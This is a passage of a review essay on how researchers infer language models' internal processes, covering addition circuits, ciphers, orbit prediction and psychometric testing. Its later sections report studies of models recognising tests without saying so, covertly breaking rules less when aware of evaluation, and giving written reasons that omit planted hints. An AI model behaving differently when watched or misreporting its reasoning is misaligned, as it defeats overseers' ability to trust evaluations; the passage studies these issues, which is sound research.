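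They also tested sums of up to 11 numbers. With four numbers, the carry from the units can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28, so the carry to the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the units. The researchers predicted a score of 88% for the first digit of such sums. When the prompt contained one solved example, Gemma scored 91% and Mistral 81%. These scores seem fairly close to the prediction, but the prediction assumes that the model chooses between possible carries at random. The possible carries are not equally likely, and a model that always chose the more likely one would be right about 95% of the time with random digits. Almost any hypothesis would also predict that longer sums are harder, so comparing different kinds of two-number sum is the better test.

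Llama-3-8B can write three digits at once, and it got the first digit right in all the difficult three-digit sums. Baeumel and colleagues then gave it six-digit numbers, so it had to write the answer in two parts. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to write 223 before it reaches the digits that cause the carry. On sums like this, its accuracy on the last digit of the first part fell sharply, but not when the carry came from the next digit. The limit seems to apply where the model has to write one part of an answer before the next.

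All three models were small and had to answer without showing any working. A model that wrote out the addition from right to left could record each carry as it went, so it would not need to look ahead.

### What the models do inside

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) searched several models for groups of neurons that each handle one digit position. They tested each group by copying its activity from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the units group controls only the last digit, copying its activity from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 573.

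In Llama 3 and OLMo 2, the swaps mainly affected the intended digit. They changed the answer to exactly the predicted number in 15 to 68.5% of additions, depending on the model and the digit position. The groups of neurons were large. In Llama-3-8B, they included an average of about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in the layers the researchers examined. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the models process digits separately, but it does not isolate a small, complete mechanism for each digit.

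Another swap tested whether the group also handles carries. The researchers took the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 and 5 make 12, and put it into 347 + 231. If the group did handle carries, the answer should have become 582. The model's answer shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, so some other part of the network apparently computes the carries.

The researchers found internal evidence of a limited look-ahead in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. While the model was preparing the hundreds digit, many neurons distinguished between different sums of the hundreds digits. Others distinguished between sums of the tens digits, but only in a few layers, and no neurons met the researchers' threshold for distinguishing between sums of the units digits. This fits the errors described above, although those errors came from an earlier Gemma model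 and the additions in this test involved no carries.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add small numbers by a different method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model adds 36 and 59. They broke its activity into *features*, patterns that tend to stand for something recognisable, and estimated how each feature influenced the others.

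They found two paths running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" to get "near 92". The other uses what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95. The model gets the right tens digit without a separate carrying step, because the estimate of size already includes the effect of the units. (When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the usual method of carrying the 1.)

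The last-digit path also works outside arithmetic problems. In one text, Claude had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude's answer changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Nobody looking only at Claude's answers to sums would have chosen a journal reference as a test of addition.

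A rough estimate of size might also explain the errors of Mistral and Gemma. When the tens digits add up to 9, the answer always lies within ten of a multiple of 100, as 398 and 401 do, so a small error in the estimate could change the first digit. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing 256 + 149 with 252 + 153. Both sums equal 405, so an imprecise estimate should cause errors equally often on both, but a one-digit look-ahead should cause errors only on 256 + 149, where the tens digits add up to 9.

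The published results already favour the look-ahead over an imprecise estimate. Some sums in which a carry from the units stops at the tens also have answers just below a multiple of 100, such as 257 + 138 = 395. If the researchers chose the digits at random, about 20 of their 100 sums were like this. Mistral was wrong on more than a fifth of the difficult sums, so if it were relying on an imprecise estimate, it should have missed four or five of these 20 as well, but it missed none.

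### Circles, months and several accounts of the same skill

Other researchers describe how models add in geometric terms. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating positions on it, much as one adds hours on a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a related scheme in Llama 3.1 8B, where each number has a position on several circles. The number 17 is at 1 on a circle of two positions, at 2 on a circle of five, at 7 on a circle of ten and at 17 on a circle of a hundred. The model adds the positions on each circle separately, and the results together give the total.

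In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama works out the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons from one layer for days, months and ordinary sums. The researchers had correctly described Llama's representation of the twelve months as a circle, but that shape suggested the wrong algorithm, in which Llama moves halfway round the circle from August to February.

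Both algorithms give February, so correct answers could not have distinguished them, but errors might. A mistake of ten in the sum would turn 14 into 4 (April) or 24 (December), each two months from February. A slight mistake on a circle of months would give January or March. If the model often missed by two months and rarely by one, ordinary addition would be the better explanation.

The evidence for Llama's mechanism also has limits, and Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". To change the model's answers, the researchers had to make the circular signals many times stronger than normal. A system may respond to such extreme signals in ways that matter little in its normal operation.

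These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A number's position on the circle of ten gives the same information as its last digit. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", with neurons that respond, for example, to answers between 200 and 290. Baeumel and colleagues looked at a small sample of neurons and found one in the units group that responds to even answers and one in the hundreds group that responds to answers from 900 to 999. They suggest that the heuristics may be parts of the digit-by-digit method. Still, researchers who can record every neuron have described the same skill in terms of digits, circles and heuristics, and it is not yet clear how much of each model's performance any of these descriptions accounts for.

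Researchers can give a complete account of a network's computation when they design the network for that purpose. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) took the type of model used for language, trained it to add whole numbers, and checked its entire algorithm, including rare cases. They report no known failures. Their model had only a narrow task to learn, whereas Llama and Claude learned addition along with many other things.

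### Predictions from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Shunyu Yao and colleagues predicted that, because language models learn to predict likely text, likelihood would affect their performance even on tasks where it should make no difference. One of their tests used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "dog" becomes "grj". Undoing the shift takes the same steps whatever the message says, so someone who followed the rule would do equally well on sensible and strange messages.

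GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13, which people have long used online to hide spoilers, than with less common shifts. These results count against simple rule-following, but they do not show that GPT-4 skips the decoding steps. Suppose the correct word is unusual, and a noisy calculation gives odds of 4 to 1 for it over a common word. If the common word is 20 times as likely in ordinary text, a model that combines these odds will put the common word ahead by 5 to 1, and so give the wrong answer even though it carried out the decoding.

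In 2024 Akshara Prabhakar, Tom Griffiths and McCoy looked for evidence that models carry out the decoding steps. They asked models to write out the decoding letter by letter and varied the shift. If a model moves along the alphabet one place at a time, larger shifts should cause more errors. But a shift of 25 is the same as moving one place in the other direction, so a model that can go either way should make few errors on it. Accuracy fell as the shift grew towards the middle of the range and rose again for the largest shifts, as expected of a model that can go either way. It was also unusually high for a shift of 13, which takes the most steps but is the most familiar. Varying the likelihood of the answer could still move GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 70%.

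This experiment came closer to identifying a process than the first one. A memorised table for each cipher would explain the models' success with a shift of 13, but not why a shift of 25 was easier than a shift of 12. The models seem to combine memory, likelihood and an error-prone version of the rule.

*Reasoning models* write out long working before they answer, and their developers train them to reach correct solutions as well as to predict text. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also produced more working for the unlikely messages. Newer models may decode nearly every message correctly. Accuracy would then no longer show the effect of a message's likelihood, but the amount of working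 still could.

The length of a model's written reasoning, like a response time, is evidence about its computation only if we assume a link between the two. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a longer chain of reasoning may reflect habits of style, and that what a model writes may have little influence on its answer. In the cipher experiment, accuracy and the length of the reasoning support the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that the length differs only because of style.

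In 2024, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in language models that raise or lower the score of every word fragment according to how common it is. Such neurons could make a model favour common words when it is uncertain, which is one way likelihood could affect an answer. But Stolfo's team did not study ciphers, and the *Embers* experiments concern whole sentences as well as single words. Researchers therefore still infer the internal steps behind the cipher results mostly from behaviour.

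### Has a model that predicts orbits learned Newton's law?

Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Newton later explained those paths with a force between any two masses, which falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. A model trained on orbits could predict the next position from the shape of the path or from the force. If both methods work equally well, its predictions of orbits won't reveal which one it uses.

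In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tried to separate the two by giving such a model a little new training. They wanted to find its *inductive bias*, its tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another. Their test has four steps:

1. Specify the *state*, the information that the suspected theory uses. For Newton's mechanics this includes the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies.
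2. Make many small sets of training examples. In each set, the correct output is a different function of the state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model briefly on each set.
4. See how the copies respond to new inputs, and compare them with a reference system that receives the true state directly.

Suppose two planets have different histories but now have the same mass, position and velocity around identical stars. Newton's theory predicts the same future for both. A model that organises its knowledge according to Newton's theory should give the same output for both planets, whichever function the researchers have just taught it. If it often gives different outputs, it is probably generalising from its examples on some other basis.

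The researchers trained a model on simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly, but it showed little inductive bias towards the Newtonian state. They then trained it on a small sample of forces and looked for a formula that described its predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. A reference system with the true state recovered Newton's law from the same kind of data.

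This shows that the model's skill at predicting orbits did not carry over to forces. It is less clear that the model had no Newtonian process. Brief training changes the network, and a different training method might make better use of what the network had already learned. The model might also compute something equivalent to a force in a form that the new output cannot easily use. Similarly, a person who can catch a ball may still be unable to calculate its acceleration after a few physics lessons.

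In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found with probes that it kept track of the whole board. When they changed the internal record of a square, the network began to choose moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it used the record. But when Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive-bias test to Othello models, they found that the models generalized from new examples mainly according to which next moves were legal, and tended to give the same output for different boards with the same legal moves. A network can evidently use one representation for its original task and rely on something simpler when it learns a new one, so a poor result on the test doesn't prove that the representation is absent.

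Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the orbit problem in *From Kepler to Newton*. They found that technical choices, such as dividing space into separate cells instead of predicting continuous coordinates, had made the task harder for the network. With better choices and a long history of positions, the network learned to fit ellipses. When they gave it only the most recent positions, its internal activity came to represent the force.

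The reason is that a few recent positions are enough to use Newton's law but give a poor view of the whole ellipse. For short, equal time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

If a body moves from 0 to 10 in one step and its acceleration is −1, its next position is about 20 − 0 − 1 = 19. The ellipse is easier to find from a long record of positions. The failure Vafa and colleagues found was therefore real, but specific to one way of training the network. Liu and colleagues used the network's internals to show which process it used instead when it was trained differently.

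### Behavioural and internal methods compared

The cases differ in how much the behavioural tests established and in how much the internals changed the conclusion.

| Case | Conclusion from behaviour | Contribution from the internals |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and word overlap | The model relies on a shortcut | Copies with different strategies have measurably different weights |
| Sums in Mistral and Gemma | Information about distant carries is weak | Probes suggested the hypothesis, and neurons in a related model support it |
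| Sums in Claude | The model can add | It combines a rough size with a last digit |
| Months in Llama | The model can count months | It uses ordinary addition, although it represents months in a circle |
| Ciphers in GPT-4 | Likelihood, familiarity and number of steps all matter | Neurons for word frequency offer one possible cause |
| Orbits | Skill at predicting positions does not extend to forces | Changing how much history the network sees can change what it represents |

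Behavioural tests came closest to identifying a process with the ciphers and with the sums that Mistral and Gemma got wrong. In both cases the researchers had a hypothesis about intermediate steps and could predict which inputs would make those steps fail. The orbit test mainly revealed a failure, because the researchers knew what a Newtonian model should do but had no specific account of what their model was doing instead. Internal evidence most clearly overturned conclusions drawn from behaviour when the model's answers were correct, as with Claude's sums and Llama's months, where observers had no reason to doubt that the model used the obvious method.

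Researchers who favour behavioural methods can point out that many internal findings depend on behavioural questions. Someone who has not noticed that a carry through a 9 causes trouble has little reason to investigate how a network handles it. Krakauer argued for analysing behaviour carefully, and He and colleagues extend that argument to artificial networks. Behavioural tests also work on closed models. Lindsey and colleagues could trace Claude's arithmetic because they work for the company that owns the model, but an outsider could test only its answers.

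Some claims may also be more directly about behaviour than mechanism. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, ask whether language models, if they think at all, make inferences or only associations. They propose to test this by finding out what can change a model's transitions from one idea to another, since on their account only certain non-rational interventions can change an association. They prefer this to examining the internals, which they think is better for showing what a model represents than what kind of transition it makes. Their choice depends on a premise about what can change associations and inferences, which critics could dispute.

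Those who favour internal methods reply that a model could produce the same good answers in too many different ways. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. The arithmetic findings support part of this case, because Claude's answers gave a misleading impression of its method, and deliberate concealment isn't needed to explain that. Interventions can also test a proposed step directly, as when changing one feature changed the output from 1995 to 1998.

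However, internal methods have not yet completely explained any large model. The digit swaps often failed, and the tests of Llama's circles needed unnaturally strong signals. In studies of Claude, Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to use strong interventions and got unexpected results. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Shah and colleagues suggest a standard that both groups could accept. They are mainly concerned with language models as models of human thought, and they treat a match in one model as at most proof that such a match is possible. To learn which parts of a model matter, they recommend using diagnostic stimuli to compare different models, training methods and versions with parts removed. For addition, that would mean giving several models pairs of sums such as 256 + 149 and 252 + 153, then altering the signals for the units digit. If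 a model makes only weak use of digits beyond the next one, strengthening those signals should correct many of its errors on the first sum and make little difference to the second.

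## When the system recognises, remembers or reinterprets the test

Researchers who give a model carefully chosen sums want to know how it adds in general, not only during their experiment. They therefore also assume that it uses the same process outside the test. This assumption is most likely to fail when the system has information about the test.

### People who guess what the experimenter wants

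In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne coined the term *demand characteristics* for the cues from which people in an experiment infer what the experimenter expects. He had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue, and had asked them to add columns of numbers, tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They went on for hours, and many assumed he was testing their endurance.

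Two years later Orne and Karl Scheibe showed that such cues could produce a result by themselves. Other researchers had reported that people become confused and restless when isolated with little to see or hear. Orne and Scheibe left people alone for four hours in an ordinary, well-lit room. Beforehand, they had some people sign a release form and showed them a panic button and a tray of emergency drugs. They told the others that they were a control group. The first group showed more of the supposed effects of isolation, although both groups sat in the same conditions.

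The same problem arose with mental images. In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to picture a map they had memorised and imagine a speck moving across it. People took longer when the speck had further to go, which suggested that mental images are laid out in something like space. But people could also have produced this pattern from their knowledge that longer journeys take longer. David Mitchell and Charles Richman described the task to people who had not done it and asked them to guess the times. Their guesses also rose with distance.

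Pylyshyn's criterion guards against this problem by requiring that a basic mental operation not change with what a person knows or wants. In *Computation and cognition* (1980), he called operations that meet this criterion *cognitively impenetrable*. A process that fails it depends on the representations and algorithms a person happens to be using at the time.

Displays of rotating dots do well by this criterion. Viewers know that the dots are moving on a flat screen, but they still see a solid object. Hildreth and colleagues knew that their three-dot arrangements were rigid, but the dots sometimes seemed to drift apart anyway. Perotti and colleagues told observers after every answer whether they were right, but the observers still could not reliably detect some large deformations. Trying harder to please the experimenter does not let observers see what their visual system does not register.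 On a questionnaire, by contrast, anyone can tell what "I worry about things" is about and choose whichever answer they like.

The protection applies to what people see more than to what they report. Someone rating rigidity from 1 to 9 has to decide how much wobble to tolerate, and a hint from the experimenter could change that decision.

A language model receives the instructions, the test item and any hints about the test's purpose as one text, so any of them may influence the answer. Tests of ability are partly protected from this, because a model that has too little information about a distant carry cannot get the sum right by working out what the researchers hope to see.

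### Test items in the training data

Psychologists have published many of their questionnaires, so a model's training data may include the questions and the scoring rules. Researchers call such items *contaminated*. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. When they hid the most informative word in each item, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 79% of the time.

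The models were also very good at identifying which trait an item measures. They averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing among five traits would give 0.2. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to choose answers that would produce a particular score, it missed by an average of 0.1 points, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

The hidden words are the strongest evidence here for memory. A person who had never seen the questionnaire could also work out which trait an item measures and how to score high on it. When the researchers gave models only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the average model's version of the item was no closer to the original than a general description of the trait would be, though GPT-5's was considerably closer. The results show that models know a lot about these questionnaires, but not that this knowledge changes their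 ordinary answers.

To find out whether a model recognises published test items, an experimenter could write new items for the same traits, keep them offline and mix them with the published ones. If people answer the two sets alike but the model does not, familiarity with the published items is a likely reason.

Another control keeps the structure of a task but replaces its familiar words. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. Models are known to favour certain moves in this game, so the researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z when models played. GPT-5 still adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than the human players, who had only three seconds for each move. A habit of choosing "rock" cannot explain this performance,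 although a model might still recognise the game from its rules.

### Answers given in character

A model can write in the voice of almost anyone, so its answers may describe a character, or *persona*. One prompt in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tells a model to speak as a given character and not to reveal that it is an AI, even if asked directly. If the model then describes its childhood, this shows that it can follow the prompt.

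The helpful assistant that users normally meet is also a persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links it to a direction in a model's internal activity. Deliberate prompting can push the model away from the assistant end of this direction, and some ordinary conversations make it drift away gradually. A test at the start of a conversation may therefore measure a different persona from the one a user meets much later.

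A long questionnaire may change how a model presents itself. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Aadesh Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave more socially desirable answers as they completed more items, with shifts of up to 1.2 standard deviations. A person of average agreeableness who shifted that much would score higher than about 88% of people.

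Experimenters can check for this by asking each question in a new conversation and then all of them in one. They can also repeat the test with no assigned persona, with several different ones, and after a long conversation on another subject. A tendency that survives all these changes probably belongs to the model rather than to one character. With access to the model's internals, they could also check whether it is as close to its usual assistant persona in the test as in ordinary use.

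### Human tests that measure something else

Even when a test is new to a model, it may not measure the same thing in the model as it does in people. A fair comparison of two groups requires *measurement invariance*, which *Position* (2025) explains as the test's items measuring the same thing in both groups.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, examined this with 56 models and large samples of people. Their method relies on pairs of items that point in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who tends to choose high numbers whatever the question will agree with both. If *f* is the average answer to the first kind of item and *r* the average answer to the second, then on a scale from 1 to 5

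trait = 3 + (*f* − *r*)/2 and response bias = (*f* + *r*)/2 − 3

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Calm person | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Respondent who always chooses 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

On the first item alone, the anxious person and the respondent who always chooses 5 look the same.

Among 20,993 people, those who scored high on the worried items tended to score low on the calm ones, with a correlation of −0.82, while among the models the correlation was +0.68. If trait and bias are independent, bias accounts for (1 + correlation)/2 of the differences between respondents, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across five personality traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the differences between people and 81 to 90% of those between models. Some models tended to choose high numbers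 and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the results. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones, but more biased than the average person.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about four older models. The models' answers to a survey about online shopping generally met the usual standards of validity, including agreement between items meant to measure the same thing. But all 13 items were worded in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues found that models look very consistent on such tests, but that this consistency falls to about zero when half the items are reversed. Li and colleagues also started each survey with a random answer and showed the model its earlier answers each time, so it could have produced agreement by continuing the pattern. Neither problem easily explains why the answers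 also distinguished how useful the shoppers found the recommendations from how easy they found them to use.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that models should not have to pass strict tests of measurement invariance, because even groups of people often fail them. That is a reasonable defence against small discrepancies, but it does not help much when the correlation between the two kinds of item is strongly negative in people and strongly positive in models.

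Replacing questionnaires with behavioural tasks does not remove the problem. In the Stroop test, people name the colour in which a word is printed while ignoring the word, which may name another colour. In *CogBattery* (2026), a conflict between word and colour reduced people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and models' accuracy from 92.6% to 55.5%. Models answered with the word itself in 38% of the conflicting trials, and people did so in 4%. The models' errors may have a different cause from people's, rather than being an exaggerated form of the same difficulty. Psychologists usually explain the human effect by a race between fast, habitual reading and slower colour naming, but the text version of the test leaves out the time pressure and the physical response.

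### Recognising that a test is under way

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In September 2025 the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. They also found evidence that awareness affected behaviour, as models were less likely to break rules covertly when their reasoning mentioned a test. A low rate of misconduct in a test may therefore be partly due to the model's awareness that it is being tested.

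These figures count only what a model writes. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compares what 11 models write with their internal activity, using 400 descriptions of situations, half of them tests and half ordinary use. A probe scored each description from the model's internal activity, and the model separately had to say whether it described a test or ordinary use. The first column below gives the probability that the probe's scores put a random test and a random case of ordinary use in a consistent order, where 0.5 is chance.

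| Model | Internal separation | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The two columns use different scales. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.79 allows about 72% correct answers. The small Qwen model still answered at chance, although its activity contained useful information. Llama's result is harder to interpret because the model gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. The small Gemma model did better than its probe score would allow, so the probe must have missed some of the information the model used.

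*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined whether six models say, unprompted, that they are being tested. Probes distinguished test questions from real users' messages with a separation above 0.7 in every model, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness. The probe also didn't predict which questions would lead a model to mention a test, and the correlation never reached 0.19. All the questions in that comparison came from the same test, so there was less variation for a probe to detect. The probe may also have been detecting the style of test questions, which a model could register without inferring anything about who is asking.

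Pushing the activity of four models towards the "test" end usually made them mention being tested more often. This suggests that the internal signal can influence what a model says, though it rarely does under normal conditions.

A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it has not recognised one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards does not solve the problem, because the question may prompt recognition that was absent before. One solution is to train a model to leave a visible mark whenever it takes a situation for a test. An earlier model of this kind added optional labels to its code when it was being tested, but not in ordinary use. Such marks let researchers study recognition case by case, although trained recognition may work differently from recognition that arises without training.

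Telling a model in its instructions that a situation is real does not seem to stop it from classifying the situation as a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models often still did so, apparently because of the style of the prompts. The paper attributes apparent misbehaviour in such tests to sycophancy towards researchers, a tendency to give them what they seem to want. If that is right, models respond to demand characteristics, as human participants do.

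A better control is to change the cues. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 records of safety researchers using a coding assistant. An automated tester took the first request from each record and tried to recreate the rest of the interaction, and a judge compared the recreation with the original for realism. Since the task was the same in both, an unconvincing recreation suggested a fault in the simulated surroundings.

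Evaluators also need a baseline, because models sometimes mention tests even in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam does this in safety tests and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards. This similarity makes it less likely that the other tests were obviously artificial but, as the report acknowledges, does not rule out that the model recognised them without saying so.

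### A model's account of its own reasoning

When Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but its internals had combined a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. Schools teach the carrying method, and Claude had presumably learned to describe it from text about arithmetic. The explanation is also a behaviour, and an investigator has to find out what produced it.

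People misdescribe their reasons too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 argument that people often explain their choices using general beliefs about how such choices are made. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

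Models can also give reasons for their answers that leave out what influenced them. In one experiment, the first option was the correct answer to every example in the prompt. Models then chose the first option on new questions but gave other reasons for their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints to the answers, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

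Some self-reports are more accurate. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. The first made better predictions, which suggests that it had information unavailable to an outsider. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues tested models' judgements about grammar in 2025, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

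*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity for a concept, added it during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials under the best conditions. Because the researchers had added the concept themselves, they knew what an accurate report would be. Trials without an added concept showed how often the model claimed to notice something anyway.

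*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that models may detect only that something is odd, without recognising a change to their internal state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) partly answers this objection. Its researchers altered the model's internal activity at different positions in the text and asked the model to report the position. They found some internal components that influence whether the model reports a change and others that influence which position it gives. These findings make it less plausible that the model detects only a vague oddness, but the evidence that it represents the state as its own remains indirect.

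The same approach could test Claude's explanation of its arithmetic. An investigator could alter Claude's internal estimate of the answer's size, then ask again how Claude found the answer. If the answer changed but Claude still described carrying the 1, the explanation would not depend on the process that produced the answer.
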